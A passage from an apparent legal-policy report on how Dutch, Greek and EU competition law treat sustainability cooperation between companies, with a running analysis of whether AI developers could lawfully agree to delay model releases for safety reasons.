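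In July it considered a shipbuilding proposal. A government-backed programme aims to develop about 30 ships with lower emissions, but the companies involved record and exchange technical data in incompatible ways. One company may enter a length of "100" in centimetres and another may read it as metres. The Dutch Maritime Network, which represents the industry, proposed common formats and rules for access to data. Data owners would keep their data on their own systems and mark it as public, partly visible or restricted to chosen partners.

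The standards risked shutting out some companies or revealing rivals' plans. In its *Informal guidance regarding the Digital Collaboration program* (2026), ACM considered it plausible that the network could avoid both. Anyone affected could take part, the results would be published, and companies could also use other standards. Participation was voluntary, except for companies that received a subsidy to develop the ships. The network would also write a protocol on competition law. ACM advised it to keep access logs and secure accounts, because it is easy to forget who can see data shared with a whole group.

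The whole shipbuilding programme might save 230 million tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050. ACM used this figure only to establish that the data rules served a sustainability goal, not to weigh the savings against any harm. It could not have applied the exemption because the network had not yet worked out the rules in detail. In the opinion, ACM also says it is open to giving informal guidance on cooperation for resilience, such as reducing dependence on foreign suppliers. In ACM's *Maritime sector is allowed to build vessels with a reduced burden*, Snoep invited companies with questions about sustainability or resilience to contact the authority informally.

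The clothing opinion, also from July, concerned an experiment to test whether return fees would lead customers to send back fewer clothes. Dutch customers send back about a quarter of the clothes they buy online, and many shops charge nothing for returns. The trade association Thuiswinkel.org wanted three to five shops to take part. Each would choose its own fee but promise not to change its return policy during part of the study, which should take about a year in total.

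ACM's *Informal guidance regarding study into return costs of online stores* (2026) relied on several safeguards, because the agreement would temporarily freeze something that matters to customers. The participants would probably account for no more than 20% of online clothing sales. They would not know who else was taking part or when the others changed their policies. An independent research agency would collect the data and report only combined results. ACM found no appreciable restriction of competition, but warned that the association could not use the results to recommend prices and that any further agreement would need its own assessment.

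### Were the approvals easy cases?

Kuipers, Beetstra and van Roosmalen (2022), in *A risk of "greenwashing" by competition authorities?*, suspected that ACM was applying its sustainability guidelines to agreements that did not need them. They noted that ACM had estimated costs and benefits for the coal plants but not for the Shell and TotalEnergies plan, for which they thought an ordinary exemption was likely anyway. They also thought the garden retailers could have assessed their own agreement without ACM's help.

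Their clearest example is an agreement by Coca-Cola, another supplier and two supermarket chains to remove the plastic handles from multipacks of soft drinks and water. More than 70% of the multipacks in the Netherlands would lose their handles. White & Case report that market research had shown the handles played no part in competition, and that each company decided for itself when to drop them. Kuipers and colleagues doubted that this would help the environment much, and pointed out that companies save money by using less plastic.

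ACM's reasoning in the cases above supports the criticism:

| ACM's reasoning | Agreements |
|---|---|
| Restricts competition, and buyers gain too little | Coal plants, Chicken of Tomorrow |
| May restrict competition, but meets the ordinary conditions for exemption | Shell and TotalEnergies |
| Only helps to enforce existing law | Garden retailers, waste collectors |
| No appreciable restriction | Soft-drink handles, TruStone, thrift stores, shipbuilding, clothing returns |

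The metals agreement probably belongs in the last row, since it imposes similar duties to TruStone. Only the waste collectors relied on either of the policy rule's two situations, namely compliance with existing rules. The garden retailers benefited from the same reasoning a year before the rule existed. None of these agreements needed the exception for environmental damage, whose predecessor in the draft guidelines appears only as an additional argument in the Shell and TotalEnergies opinion.

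The usual reply is that companies lacked reassurance more than legal room. In September 2022 Snoep said companies were not cooperating because they feared breaking competition law. Olivier Guersent, then the Commission's most senior competition official, was less worried. He pointed out at about the same time that no company had accepted the Commission's offer to discuss such agreements. White & Case also report this disagreement. It is hard to settle because companies that fear the law may not want to approach the authority that enforces it.

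Some evidence supports Snoep's view. Hirst considered ACM's advice critical to the carbon storage project. The companies planned to set a joint price and the project would cost several billion euros, so a wrong assessment would have been expensive. Thrift stores often cannot afford legal advice, so an official opinion is useful to them even if the legal question is easy. The metal companies, however, had already cooperated for years. Kuipers and colleagues consider some exaggeration by the authority forgivable if it makes companies more comfortable discussing sustainability with each other.

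ACM's list of opinions since October 2023 includes eleven collaborations and no refusals. Companies with a risky plan have little reason to submit it for a published opinion, and ACM helps those that do to remove the problematic parts first, so the lack of refusals does not necessarily mean that ACM is lenient. The record shows that informal guidance works for agreements that are probably lawful, but it is much weaker evidence of how ACM would treat an agreement that clearly harms buyers to bring a larger benefit to everyone else.

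### The coal plan as a precedent for delay

The coal plan is the closest of these cases to a joint delay, because the companies would have agreed to withhold something that already worked and customers wanted. It also mainly affected timing. ECN assumed that without the plan, two of the plants would close at the start of 2017 and the other three at the start of 2022. The plan would have closed them one to six years earlier. The sample delay agreement would hold back models for only 90 days, but it covers 70% of the market, whereas the coal plants made up 10% of capacity.

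Kloosterhuis and Mulder (2015), in *Competition Law and Environmental Protection*, analyse the coal plan and conclude that joint cuts in capacity generally break competition law unless they bring benefits consumers could not otherwise get. The opinion on clothing returns does not change this. The shops also agreed to a temporary standstill, but they were few, did not know each other's identities and kept selling clothes throughout.

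Three features of the coal case would be awkward for AI developers. ACM counted the remaining uncertainty against the companies even though it had official values for air pollution and a model of the electricity market, and no comparable price exists for a lower risk of an AI accident. Emissions trading cancelled the largest benefit, and an agreement to delay releasing AI models could fail similarly if developers outside it used the time to release equally dangerous ones. The government's support for the Energy Agreement also did not protect the producers.

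The developers could take some encouragement from the coal case, because ACM calculated what buyers would lose and gain instead of rejecting the plan simply for limiting output. If the developers could show that a delay would benefit their own customers more than it harmed them, the coal case would not count against them on that point. They would still have to show that nothing less restrictive would work, a question ACM never had to answer for the coal plants.

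## Greece: no-action letters and the sustainability sandbox

Greece created a procedure for individual agreements, whereas Austria rewrote the conditions for exemption and the Netherlands announced which agreements its authority would leave alone. Since January 2022, companies have been able to ask the president of the Hellenic Competition Commission, the national competition authority, for a no-action letter. In this letter, the president tells them that the authority sees no reason to act against the conduct they described. Companies with a sustainability project can apply through an online platform, which the authority calls a sandbox.

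### What Article 37A allows

The president's power comes from Article 37A of Law 3959/2011, the Greek competition act, titled *Προστασία του ελεύθερου ανταγωνισμού* (2011) ("Protection of free competition"). Like Article 101, the act prohibits restrictive agreements and exempts those that meet four conditions. The president may issue a letter if the agreement either falls outside the prohibition or meets all four conditions. The letter must also have a public-interest reason, and the act gives sustainable development as an example. Companies worried that their conduct might abuse a dominant position can ask for a similar letter.

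The public interest requirement therefore applies in addition to all four conditions. The clean-air agreement whose buyers lose €50 million and get back €10 million passes the Austrian test. In Greece the president would first have to conclude that those buyers had received a fair share, and Article 37A does not change what a fair share is. Chambers' *The Modernisation of Greek Competition Law* calls the no-action letter a "letter of comfort" and agrees with commentators who consider its scope limited.

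The letter also does not cover Article 1A of the act, which companies might break while they are still planning an agreement. Since July 2022, this article has prohibited a company from inviting another to join an agreement whose object is to fix prices, share markets, or limit production, technical development or investment. Companies with a turnover below €50 million and fewer than 250 employees are exempt. A larger company that proposes a joint phase-out to its rivals can defend the invitation under the same four conditions, but Article 37A does not provide for a letter about it. The company therefore takes some legal risk before it has an agreement to show the authority.

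### Three conditions for applying

The authority set out the procedure in a decision of 11 July 2022, the Hellenic Competition Commission's *Απόφαση αριθμ. 789/2022* (2022). Before its staff will examine an application, the companies must document that:

1. an overriding reason of public interest applies to their case;
2. they face real uncertainty, because the agreement raises a new or difficult question of competition law, typically one that neither the Greek authority, the European Commission nor any Greek or EU court has examined; and
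3. the agreement is of major importance to them and, more generally, to the national economy.

The requirement of real uncertainty excludes companies that only want reassurance. The Dutch thrift stores, for instance, wanted to negotiate standard contract terms that had no appreciable effect on competition. ACM could give them an opinion, but in Greece they would have struggled to show that their question was new or difficult.

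The requirement of major importance fits badly with the authority's reasons for having the procedure. In the same decision, the authority explains that most Greek companies are small and may need to combine their projects to raise money for the green transition. It adds that Greece's long financial crisis may have widened the funding gap, and that uncertainty about competition law makes investors more reluctant. But a few small companies sharing a cleaner machine will rarely matter to the national economy, unless the authority counts the project's value as an example to others.

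The staff also turn away applications that are purely hypothetical, submitted on behalf of a third party, or raise the same issue as a case already before the authority or the courts. So a law firm cannot test an idea for an unnamed client, and companies cannot use a letter to influence an ongoing dispute.

Even companies that meet all these conditions have no right to a letter. The authority decides whether to issue one by considering how much competition there is in the market, how much the project would contribute to sustainability, and whether the companies could achieve the same thing with less harm to competition.

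### Which public interests count

Companies should find it easy to name a public interest because the authority defines sustainable development broadly, as meeting the needs of present generations without endangering those of future ones. The definition includes social and economic aims as well as environmental ones. The authority's examples are lower greenhouse gas emissions, technology such as "smart cities", and helping small companies become greener.

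Sustainability is only one example of a public interest the authority accepts. It also accepts any that Greek or EU courts have recognised, including public order, public security, public health, the protection of consumers and workers, the fight against fraud, animal health, intellectual property, national heritage, and social and cultural policy. The authority adds the supply of essential goods in a crisis, energy self-sufficiency, regional development, decent working conditions and social cohesion. Competitors in almost any industry could find a relevant interest on this list, and AI developers could cite public security or consumer protection.

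The Austrian clause covers only ecological benefits, and the more generous part of the Dutch policy rule covers only environmental damage. The Greek list is far longer, but it determines only who may apply for a no-action letter, not who receives one. The Dutch companies behind the Chicken of Tomorrow could have tried to apply in Greece, for example on the grounds of animal health. They would still have had to explain why shoppers received a fair share of the benefits when the measures cost more than shoppers were willing to pay.

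### From application to letter

The decision sets a time limit for each stage:

| Stage | Time limit | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| The staff check the application | 20 working days after it is complete | They reject it or go on to assess it |
| The staff assess the law and the economics | Three months after telling the companies that they will do so | They recommend a letter, with or without conditions and for all or part of the plan, or a refusal |
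| The president decides | 20 days after the recommendation | The companies receive a letter or a refusal |

The procedure should take about four and a half months from a complete application, similar to the several months ACM usually needs. Companies gain nothing if the authority misses a deadline, because neither Article 37A nor the decision has a rule that treats silence as approval of a request for a letter. The authority had originally planned to follow the merger timetable, under which 90 days of silence after it opened a full investigation counted as approval.

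The companies must describe the agreement, their economic and strategic reasons for it, the results they expect and when they will carry it out. They must support this with evidence such as studies, economic analyses, presentations and other internal documents, and sign a declaration that the information is true and complete. If something important changes, they must tell the authority without being asked. The authority's staff may rely on what the companies submit and need not investigate further.

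Companies that apply therefore give an enforcement agency detailed evidence about an agreement that may be illegal, and they cannot take it back. If they withdraw their application, the staff close the file without assessing it, but the authority may use the material in later proceedings, such as an investigation it starts itself. The decision does not protect material submitted with a refused application either.

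Companies that are refused a letter may also not learn whether the authority considers their agreement unlawful or just not important enough, because the president informs them of the refusal without assessing the merits. ACM, by contrast, helps companies change a risky plan.

### What a letter contains

A no-action letter summarises the facts, gives the legal reasons why the agreement either falls outside the prohibition or meets the conditions for exemption, and concludes that there is no reason for further action. The president can attach conditions and an end date, and can choose to answer only some of the companies' questions or to address points they did not raise. The authority publishes a non-confidential version on its website, which should help other companies with similar plans.

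A no-action letter has weak legal effect. It binds neither the authority nor the courts, although Greek courts and other national competition authorities may take it into account. It is not a finding that the companies complied with the law, partly because EU law reserves to the European Commission the power to find that Article 101 does not apply. It also does not exempt the agreement, and the companies remain responsible for assessing whether it is legal.

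The president has to explain in the letter why the agreement is lawful, but this explanation is not a finding that it is. The authority is too optimistic when it writes that a letter creates legal certainty for as long as the facts stay the same. The same decision allows it to look at unchanged conduct again, especially after a complaint, so a rival who dislikes the agreement can prompt a second look.

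Article 37A also allows the president to revoke the letter on three grounds: new evidence that substantially affects the assessment, a change in the facts, and false or misleading information from the companies. In its decision, the authority counts legal developments, such as new judgments of Greek and EU courts, and changes in the market as new evidence. Bernitsas Law's *Hellenic Competition Commission decision setting out the criteria and conditions* (2023) also describes a letter that the authority can reassess later.

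Unlike ACM, the Greek authority does not promise to spare companies from fines if they relied on its advice in good faith. Under the act as it stood in 2023, the authority could fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and separately fine managers who took part in the infringement between €200,000 and €2 million each.

A no-action letter gives companies more protection in practice than in law, because an authority that had published its reasons for accepting an agreement would find it awkward to punish the companies for carrying it out as described. The letter would not stop a customer from suing for damages or the European Commission from taking up the case.

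### The authority's view of consumers

The Greek authority has argued for a more generous reading of the fair share condition. In its December 2021 note to the OECD, it opposed treating environmental agreements differently from agreements with other sustainability benefits. But ACM wanted to count benefits to society only for agreements that reduce environmental damage. The two authorities disagreed on this even though they had jointly commissioned a study on measuring such benefits and led a European working group on the subject.

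The Greek argument begins with the meaning of "consumers". Suppose a manufacturer sells only through shops that offer expert advice, which makes its products more expensive. Some buyers value the advice, while others would prefer the lower price. Competition law may accept the arrangement if it makes the product more valuable overall, even though the second group loses. The Greek authority concludes that "consumers" are an abstract category rather than a set of particular individuals, so one person's gain can offset another's loss.

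The example does not support the authority's case for counting the gains of people who never buy the product, because everyone in it is a buyer. It shows only that individual buyers may lose if buyers as a group do not, which the European Commission already accepts.

The authority also argues that a buyer who saves money today on a polluting product may suffer from climate change later, and that people not yet born cannot express their preferences in today's market. It therefore considers current consumers in a single market "the wrong proxy" for the effects of some agreements. The existing test can accommodate the point about today's buyers, since it already counts their future benefits at a discount. Including future generations goes further, because it would require the authority to count people outside the market.

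It also concedes that the buyers who care least about the environment are the hardest to compensate and may be among the poorest. The authority accepts this as part of moving demand towards sustainable products and making polluters pay, but wants to monitor how the costs fall on different groups. Schinkel raised a similar concern about the Dutch proposals.

It is unclear whether this view would help an applicant. The authority wrote the note before the European Commission confirmed the full-compensation requirement in its 2023 guidelines, and the authority's decision on no-action letters does not settle whether benefits to outsiders count. A president could rely on the broader view in a letter, but a court could reject the reasoning.

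### How the sandbox works

The Hellenic Competition Commission opened a public consultation on the sandbox on 12 July 2021 (*Proposal for the creation of a sandbox*, 2021). It planned a first round of applications for that autumn but did not launch the platform until 3 October 2022 (*Official launch of HCC’s Sandbox Platform for sustainability on Monday 3/10/2022*).

The idea comes from financial regulation, where a sandbox lets companies try out new products without immediately facing all the usual consequences. The Greek version is mainly a guided way of applying for a no-action letter, and it does not suspend any rules. In the consultation document, the Hellenic Competition Commission stresses that companies cannot use it to avoid competition law or to disguise a harmful agreement with a small environmental benefit. Companies can discuss an idea informally before they apply, then submit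 documents and exchange messages with staff through a secure part of the platform. The authority planned to appoint "sustainability advocates" to help them and to focus each year on selected industries, such as energy, recycling or food. In its 2022 decision, the authority recommends the platform for sustainability projects but does not require it.

The authority had small companies particularly in mind. It told the OECD that Greece has about 821,000 small and medium-sized companies, which produce more than half of the economy's value added. Many cannot afford cleaner production alone, and banks or investors may be less willing to fund a joint project if competition law could later stop it. The authority compared its planned letters to those the European Commission issued during the pandemic, such as a March 2021 letter about an event that brought together companies that could help produce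 vaccines.

The original proposal included more supervision than the final procedure. Companies would have carried out their project for a limited period while the authority monitored it, tested reactions in the market and held regular progress meetings. This would have been valuable because a trial produces evidence of how prices and sales respond, which an authority assessing an agreement in advance has to guess. The 2022 decision sets out no procedure for market tests or progress meetings. The president could still create something like a trial by attaching conditions and an end date to a no-action letter.

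### The authority's examples

The Hellenic Competition Commission's website for the platform, *Sustainable Development Sandbox*, illustrates the process with six hypothetical cases and no real ones. In one, two Greek manufacturers want to work together to develop washing machines that use less energy, and to stop making their older models. Each fears that, without an agreement to stop, the other would benefit from the joint effort while still selling the old machines. They also want to divide their customers, with one selling to households and the other to businesses.

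The authority might accept the phase-out, even though it limits production, because buyers would get a new, more efficient kind of machine. It would probably object to dividing the customers, which contributes too little to sustainability to justify the harm.

The case resembles the European Commission's washing-machine example, except that the producers in that example held almost the whole market. The two manufacturers here face imports of both old and new models, so buyers keep more choice and the agreement does less harm. The imports may also reduce the benefit, since people who want a cheap, inefficient machine can still buy one. The authority does not discuss this, and it gives no prices or energy savings from which to judge whether buyers would be better off. It is also surprisingly mild about the division of customers, which it calls a "vertical" restriction, as if the two companies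 were supplier and customer, although they are competitors and market sharing between competitors is normally a restriction by object.

In another example, all the dairies agree with their packaging suppliers to use cartons and bottles made mostly of recycled material, for example 75%. This makes packaging more expensive for a time. The authority is inclined to approve, because packaging is a small part of the product's cost and packaging prices should fall later. If packaging made up a tenth of the price of milk and became 10% more expensive, milk would cost 1% more. The agreement might even pass the European Commission's test, because nearly everybody buys milk or juice, so the buyers would receive most of any benefit to society.

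The authority suggests a time limit for an agreement in which the two largest makers of plastic catering products would sell them only with a recycling service. The limit would give the service time to become established and then let other companies enter the market. This is a sensible use of a conditional letter, because the restriction would end before it could do lasting damage.

Small companies are the sandbox's main audience, but few of them may need it. In the example closest to their situation, a group of small companies wants to share new machines that pollute less. The authority expects no significant effect on competition and notes that companies below certain size limits may fall outside Article 101. Such a group would have trouble showing real legal uncertainty, let alone major importance for the national economy, so it might not qualify for a no-action letter.

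### The 2021 consultation

The authority published two responses to its sandbox proposal. One came from GSEVEE, the Greek confederation of professionals, craftsmen and merchants, whose members are the kind of businesses the sandbox was meant to help. The other was a report from the American Bar Association Antitrust Law Section (2021). In a letter of 26 August 2021, the Section called the sandbox an "important initiative" and offered to discuss its comments. It spoke only for itself, because the association's governing bodies had not approved its views.

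Ioannis Lianos, then the authority's president, wrote on the platform that the positive comments had encouraged the authority to go ahead. The authority did not add a reply or a summary of the comments to its consultation page. The next steps listed there were the same after the consultation as before, except for the consultation itself, so it is hard to see what the responses changed.

The Hellenic Competition Commission also consulted on the criteria for no-action letters. Its consultation draft, *Δημόσια Διαβούλευση για τα κριτήρια και προϋποθέσεις*, is almost identical to the decision it adopted in July 2022, which still contains the statement that the authority will put the text out for consultation.

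### The record so far

No published no-action letter has been found. The Hellenic Competition Commission is supposed to post its letters online, but in April 2026 its page for them, *No-action letter*, contained only the 2022 decision. In August 2026 the sandbox website showed no completed cases, and parts of it still contained placeholder text. A Greek-language web search for letters under Article 37A also found none.

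These searches did not cover the authority's annual reports, its full list of decisions or the Greek press, so a letter may exist. The authority has to publish only the letters it issues, so there may also have been refused or withdrawn applications that it did not publish.

A recent reform of the competition act does not appear to have changed the procedure. Law 5255/2025, published on 28 November 2025, mainly concerns mergers, penalties and the authority's use of technology, including AI, in its own work. *Key Amendments To Law 3959/2011, Including Modernization Of Greek Merger Control* (Androulakakis, 2025) does not mention Article 37A, though it covers only the main amendments and may omit a smaller one. The authority still listed its 2022 decision on no-action letters five months after the reform.

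The reform may still affect applicants indirectly. The authority can now fine companies up to 1% of their worldwide turnover for failing to provide information it has formally requested. Its staff can make such requests while examining an application for a no-action letter, so an applicant that fails to provide the information could face a larger fine than before.

If companies have made little use of the procedure, its terms could explain why. A small company with a harmless project may not qualify. A large company with a risky project would have to give the authority evidence against itself to get a non-binding letter. Greek companies may also have had few agreements to propose. But ACM, which doesn't require projects to be novel or nationally important, has received a steady flow of requests.

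## What EU law allows a national exemption to do

Neither Austria's statute nor the decisions of the Dutch and Greek authorities can change Article 101. The value of a national exemption therefore depends on whether EU law also applies to the agreement, which it usually does if the agreement is sizeable.

### When national and EU law disagree

Under Article 3 of the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2003), a national authority or court that applies its own competition law to an agreement that may affect trade between member states must also apply Article 101. It may not use national competition law to prohibit such an agreement if EU law allows it.

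Article 3 does not deal with the opposite case, in which national law allows an agreement that Article 101 prohibits. The primacy of EU law settles that case. The Court of Justice established in *Costa v ENEL* (1964) that a national rule gives way when it conflicts with EU law, and it applied the principle to cartels in *Walt Wilhelm* (1969). For an agreement between companies that may affect trade between member states, the results are:

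| | Article 101 allows it | Article 101 prohibits it |
|---|---|---|
| **National law allows it** | Lawful | Unlawful |
| **National law prohibits it** | Lawful | Unlawful |

National law makes no difference to the outcome. The European Commission first proposed a simpler rule, that only EU law would apply to such agreements, which its staff defended in *The Relationship Between EC Law and National Law*, a paper for a Council working group. The member states kept their own laws applicable but accepted nearly the same result. In the recitals to the regulation, the Council of the European Union said the aim was to create a "level playing field" for agreements within the internal market.

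Companies that rely on a national law get only limited protection if it conflicts with Article 101. In *CIF* (2003), a case about a consortium of Italian match manufacturers, the Court of Justice held that a competition authority must set aside a national law that leads companies to break EU competition rules. The authority cannot fine the companies for what the law required them to do before it was set aside. If the law only encouraged their conduct or made it easier, the authority can fine them, though it must take the law into account. Austria's clause permits agreements but does not require them, so companies that used it for a cross-border agreement could still be fined.

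Article 101 would still apply if a government tried to avoid the conflict by presenting its exemption as a safety law. Article 3 allows national provisions that "predominantly pursue" an objective other than protecting competition, but this exception lifts only the limits that Article 3 itself imposes, not those of Article 101, which is part of the treaty.

### What counts as an effect on trade

The test is easy to meet. As the European Commission (2008) restated it in guidelines on shipping, objective facts must make it sufficiently probable that the agreement may influence the pattern of trade between member states. The influence can be direct or indirect, actual or potential, but it must be appreciable. Nobody has to prove that trade changed, and an agreement that increases cross-border trade can also meet the test.

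The effect-on-trade test decides only which law applies, so an agreement can affect trade and still be lawful. It applies to the agreement as a whole, according to Mayer Brown's *Commission Guidelines on the Effect on Trade Concept* (2004). Companies therefore cannot escape EU law by showing that one restriction in the agreement has no cross-border effect of its own.

Under the Commission's 2004 guidelines on effect on trade, an agreement normally has no appreciable effect if the companies' combined share of every affected market is at most 5% and their combined EU turnover in the products concerned is at most €40 million. Larger agreements need a closer look, but the legal publisher Lexis+ describes the threshold for an appreciable effect as low in practice. It notes that EU law can reach purely national agreements if they shut out some competitors or affect imports.

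### How much this leaves for Austria's clause

An agreement between Austrian companies about sales in Austria can easily affect trade between member states. In *Vereeniging van Cementhandelaren* (1972), Dutch cement dealers had agreed on prices for the Netherlands alone. The Court of Justice held that an agreement covering a whole member state by its nature reinforces the division of markets along national lines. Such an agreement makes it harder for foreign companies to enter the market, even if its terms don't mention them.

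Suppose all Austria's dairies agreed to sell milk only in returnable glass bottles. Supermarkets would reorganise their deliveries and returns around the common bottle, and a Bavarian dairy that sells milk in cartons might find it harder to keep its milk on the shelves. That possible effect on trade between member states is enough for Article 101 to apply. The dairies would then have to show that their own customers received a fair share of the benefits, however much the environment gained.

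At the other extreme, three bakeries in an Alpine valley might agree to share electric delivery vans. Their agreement would probably not affect trade between member states, but it would hardly need the clause, because it would either not restrict competition appreciably or qualify for Austria's exemption for minor cartels. The clause is useful for agreements large enough to restrict competition but too local to affect trade. Ready-mixed concrete is a plausible candidate, since it sets within hours and cannot be transported far. Bus services and waste collection within a single province are also plausible, as long as no foreign company wants to enter the market.

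Zelger (2022), in *The new sustainability exemption according to § 2(1) Austrian Cartel Act*, calls Austria's decision "bold" and finds it controversial for a member state to adopt such an exemption in light of Regulation 1/2003. Zelger also finds it unclear whether the clause is compatible with Article 101(3), because lawyers have long disagreed about whether environmental and other non-economic considerations belong in the assessment of an exemption.

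Austria can exempt purely local agreements because Article 3 of the regulation does not apply to them. Whether it can exempt other agreements depends on what Article 101(3) means, which only the Court of Justice can settle. If the Court held that benefits to society can make up for uncompensated losses to buyers, Austria would have adopted that rule before the Court confirmed it. If the Court endorsed the Commission's reading, the Austrian clause would still make a difference only for local agreements, such as those on concrete or buses. An Austrian court could refer the question to the Court of Justice, but someone would first have to bring a case.

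### Why AI developers almost always meet the test

Frontier AI developers sell the same models online throughout the EU. Under the sample delay agreement, a company in Vienna and a company in Lisbon would both wait 90 days longer for a better model. The three developers' market share and turnover are far above the limits in the Commission's rule of thumb. The release standard and the testing agreement would meet the test for the same reasons, and so would the alert agreement if it restricted competition at all.

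The developers could not solve the problem by limiting an agreement to one country. If they promised to hold back new models only in Austria, Austrian companies would lack tools that their German competitors could already use. That would divide the market along national lines, which the Court objected to in the cement case.

Agreements between smaller AI companies might occasionally fall outside EU competition law, for instance if two firms in Vienna adapt existing models for local clinics and agree on a common safety check. But cooperation between larger companies would do more to reduce the risk of serious harm.

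The Commission already applies EU competition law to AI services. In June 2026 it ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp for rival AI assistants while it investigates, according to EUbusiness' *Meta must restore access to WhatsApp to AI rivals, says EU* (2026). The case concerns a company's treatment of its rivals rather than an agreement between competitors, but it shows that the Commission is willing to intervene early in this market.

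### Why enforcement discretion reaches further

Unlike the Austrian clause, the Dutch policy rule and the Greek no-action letter can cover agreements that affect trade between member states, because an authority that decides not to investigate does not change the law. Authorities have to choose which cases to pursue. EU law allows this, and a 2019 directive requires member states to let authorities set their own priorities.

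The same feature makes the protection weak. Article 5 of Regulation 1/2003 lists the decisions that national authorities can take when they apply Article 101. They can order companies to end an infringement, adopt interim measures, accept commitments and impose fines. If the conditions for a prohibition are not met, they can decide that there are "no grounds for action on their part". The list does not include a decision that the companies have complied with the law.

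The Court of Justice confirmed this limit in *Tele2 Polska* (2011). The Polish authority had found that the telecoms company Telekomunikacja Polska had not abused a dominant position. A competitor challenged the outcome, and the Polish Supreme Court asked whether the authority could have issued a formal decision that there was no breach of EU law. The Court of Justice ruled that it could not, even if national law provided for such a decision, because the decision might stop the Commission from later finding an infringement, and the law would no longer be uniform. The case concerned dominance, but Article 5 treats agreements in the same way. This is why neither ACM nor the president of the Greek authority can make a binding finding that an agreement is lawful.

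### Relying on an authority's view

*Schenker* (2013) shows the risk of relying on assurances under national law. A group of Austrian freight forwarders had agreed on rates for consolidated shipments within Austria. A law firm had advised them that the arrangement was a minor cartel, which Austrian law exempted, and the Austrian Cartel Court had confirmed this in 1996. The Austrian competition authority later sought fines under EU law, and the companies argued that they had made an honest mistake.

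The Court of Justice held that neither the lawyers' advice nor the earlier decision protected the companies from a fine. National authorities have no power to find that companies have complied with Article 101, so they cannot give companies a legitimate expectation of compliance. The earlier decision had also assessed the arrangement only under Austrian law. A company that relies on Austria's sustainability clause and misjudges whether its agreement affects trade between member states would be in much the same position.

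The judgment also raises a question about the Dutch promise not to fine companies that followed ACM's rules in good faith. The Court accepted that a national authority can find an infringement without imposing a fine, but said that if companies broke the rules intentionally or negligently, authorities should do this only in exceptional cases. It was thinking mainly of leniency programmes, which reward cartel members for confessing. ACM's promise is probably compatible with the judgment as long as it covers only a few published agreements with modest effects. If an authority promised never to fine an entire industry for limiting its output, a court might conclude that the authority had stopped enforcing Article 101.

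### Other authorities and the courts

Under Article 11(6) of Regulation 1/2003, the Commission can take a case away from national authorities by opening its own proceedings, which ends their power to apply Article 101 to the agreement. If an authority is already working on the case, the Commission must consult it first but does not need its consent. The Commission would be reluctant to overrule ACM publicly on a minor environmental project, but an agreement between the largest AI developers is much more likely to attract its attention.

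Companies that sell throughout the EU also have to consider the competition authorities of the other 26 member states. Under Article 13, an authority may reject a complaint or suspend a case because another authority is dealing with the same agreement, but it doesn't have to. An authority that gives an informal opinion on a plan has not opened a case. Someone who disagreed with a Dutch opinion on AI safety could therefore complain to the French or Italian authority.

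The other risk is that private claimants sue for damages. In *Courage v Crehan* (2001), the Court of Justice held that anyone harmed by a breach of the EU competition rules must be able to claim damages. A 2014 directive entitles them to full compensation, including lost profits and interest. It also makes companies that broke the rules together jointly liable, with a few exceptions, so a claimant can demand the whole sum from any one of them.

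If 10,000 businesses could each show that a 90-day delay to a better model cost them €20,000, their losses would total €200 million. They could recover all of it from the developer with the most money, which would then have to seek contributions from the other two. The developers would have some practical protection, because the businesses would struggle to prove what they would have earned with a model they never had. But an authority's decision not to investigate would not protect the developers, because it does not bind the courts that hear these claims.

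The courts could also refuse to enforce the agreement. If a delay agreement breaks Article 101, it is void, and a developer that released early could use this as a defence when the others sued for the agreed penalty. A no-action letter would not prevent that, so companies that rely on the authority's enforcement discretion may be unable to enforce their agreement.

### Who can give protection throughout the EU

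Only the EU institutions can protect an agreement in every member state at once. They have four main ways of doing it:

| Route | Who adopts it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Block exemption | The Commission, if the Council has given it the power | National authorities and courts in all member states |
| Finding of inapplicability (Article 10) | The Commission, on its own initiative | National authorities and courts in all member states |
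| Sector exclusion, such as the one for farming | Parliament and the Council | All authorities, including the Commission, and all courts |
| Informal guidance | The Commission, at the companies' request | Nobody |

Companies cannot formally apply for either of the two Commission decisions that bind others. They can apply for informal guidance, but it is not binding.

### Block exemptions

A block exemption is a regulation that exempts a whole category of agreements. Companies that meet its terms do not have to prove that their agreement meets the four conditions, and national competition law may not prohibit what it exempts. The Commission and national authorities can withdraw the benefit of the exemption from an individual agreement if they find that it does not meet the four conditions.

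The Commission can adopt block exemptions only for categories that the Council has approved in an "enabling" regulation. The recitals to Regulation 1/2003 list several of these regulations, including Regulation 2821/71, which covers research and development, specialisation, and the application of standards. The Commission has used it repeatedly to adopt block exemptions for research and specialisation, most recently in 2023, but has not adopted one for standards. The Commission therefore arguably already has the power to exempt agreements on common safety tests, such as the sample release standard. Another enabling regulation lets it exempt agreements between insurers on testing and approving security devices, which is a modest precedent for exempting cooperation on safety. An exemption for sharing AI incidents would probably need a new enabling regulation from the Council.

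The Commission routinely uses block exemptions. It planned to renew the one for technology licensing in the second quarter of 2026, according to MLex's *EU Commission to adopt new tech transfer antitrust rules* (2026). But it may exempt only agreements that it can confidently expect to meet all four conditions. It normally bases that judgment on experience with individual cases, and it has no published experience with AI safety agreements. A delay agreement would be especially hard to exempt, because the exemption for joint research does not, with narrow exceptions, protect companies that limit their output or sales, even if their market shares are small.

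### Findings of inapplicability

Article 10 of Regulation 1/2003 comes closest to the formal approval that the washing-machine producers obtained in 2000. Where the EU's public interest requires it, the Commission can decide that Article 101 does not apply to a particular agreement because the agreement either does not restrict competition or meets the four conditions. In the recitals, the Council of the European Union reserves these findings for "exceptional cases", especially new types of agreement that earlier decisions have not settled. The first serious safety agreement between AI developers would fit that description.

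Such a finding would protect developers much better than any of the three national models. Under Article 16, national courts and authorities cannot contradict a Commission decision on the same agreement. Unless the EU courts had annulled the decision, a customer who sued for damages in Germany would lose on Article 101, and the developers could enforce their penalty clause.

The drawback is that the Commission decides whether to act. Developers can lobby for a finding under Article 10, but they cannot start a procedure or set a deadline. The Commission must consult a committee of national authorities before adopting a finding, and it adopted none in the first twenty years after the regulation took effect. It also could not use a finding to relax the law, because the agreement would still have to meet the fair share condition. If a delay mostly protected people who never buy a frontier model,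 the Commission would have to abandon its own reading of that condition or find enough benefit to the buyers.

### The exclusion for farming

The EU has gone further for agriculture than for any other sector. In 2021 Parliament and the Council added Article 210a to Regulation 1308/2013, the main EU law on farm markets. The article excludes certain sustainability agreements from Article 101(1). At least one party must be a farm producer, though processors and retailers can join. The agreement must aim at a higher standard than EU or national law requires for the environment, for pesticides and antimicrobial resistance, or for animal health and welfare. Any restriction of competition must be indispensable to achieving that standard.

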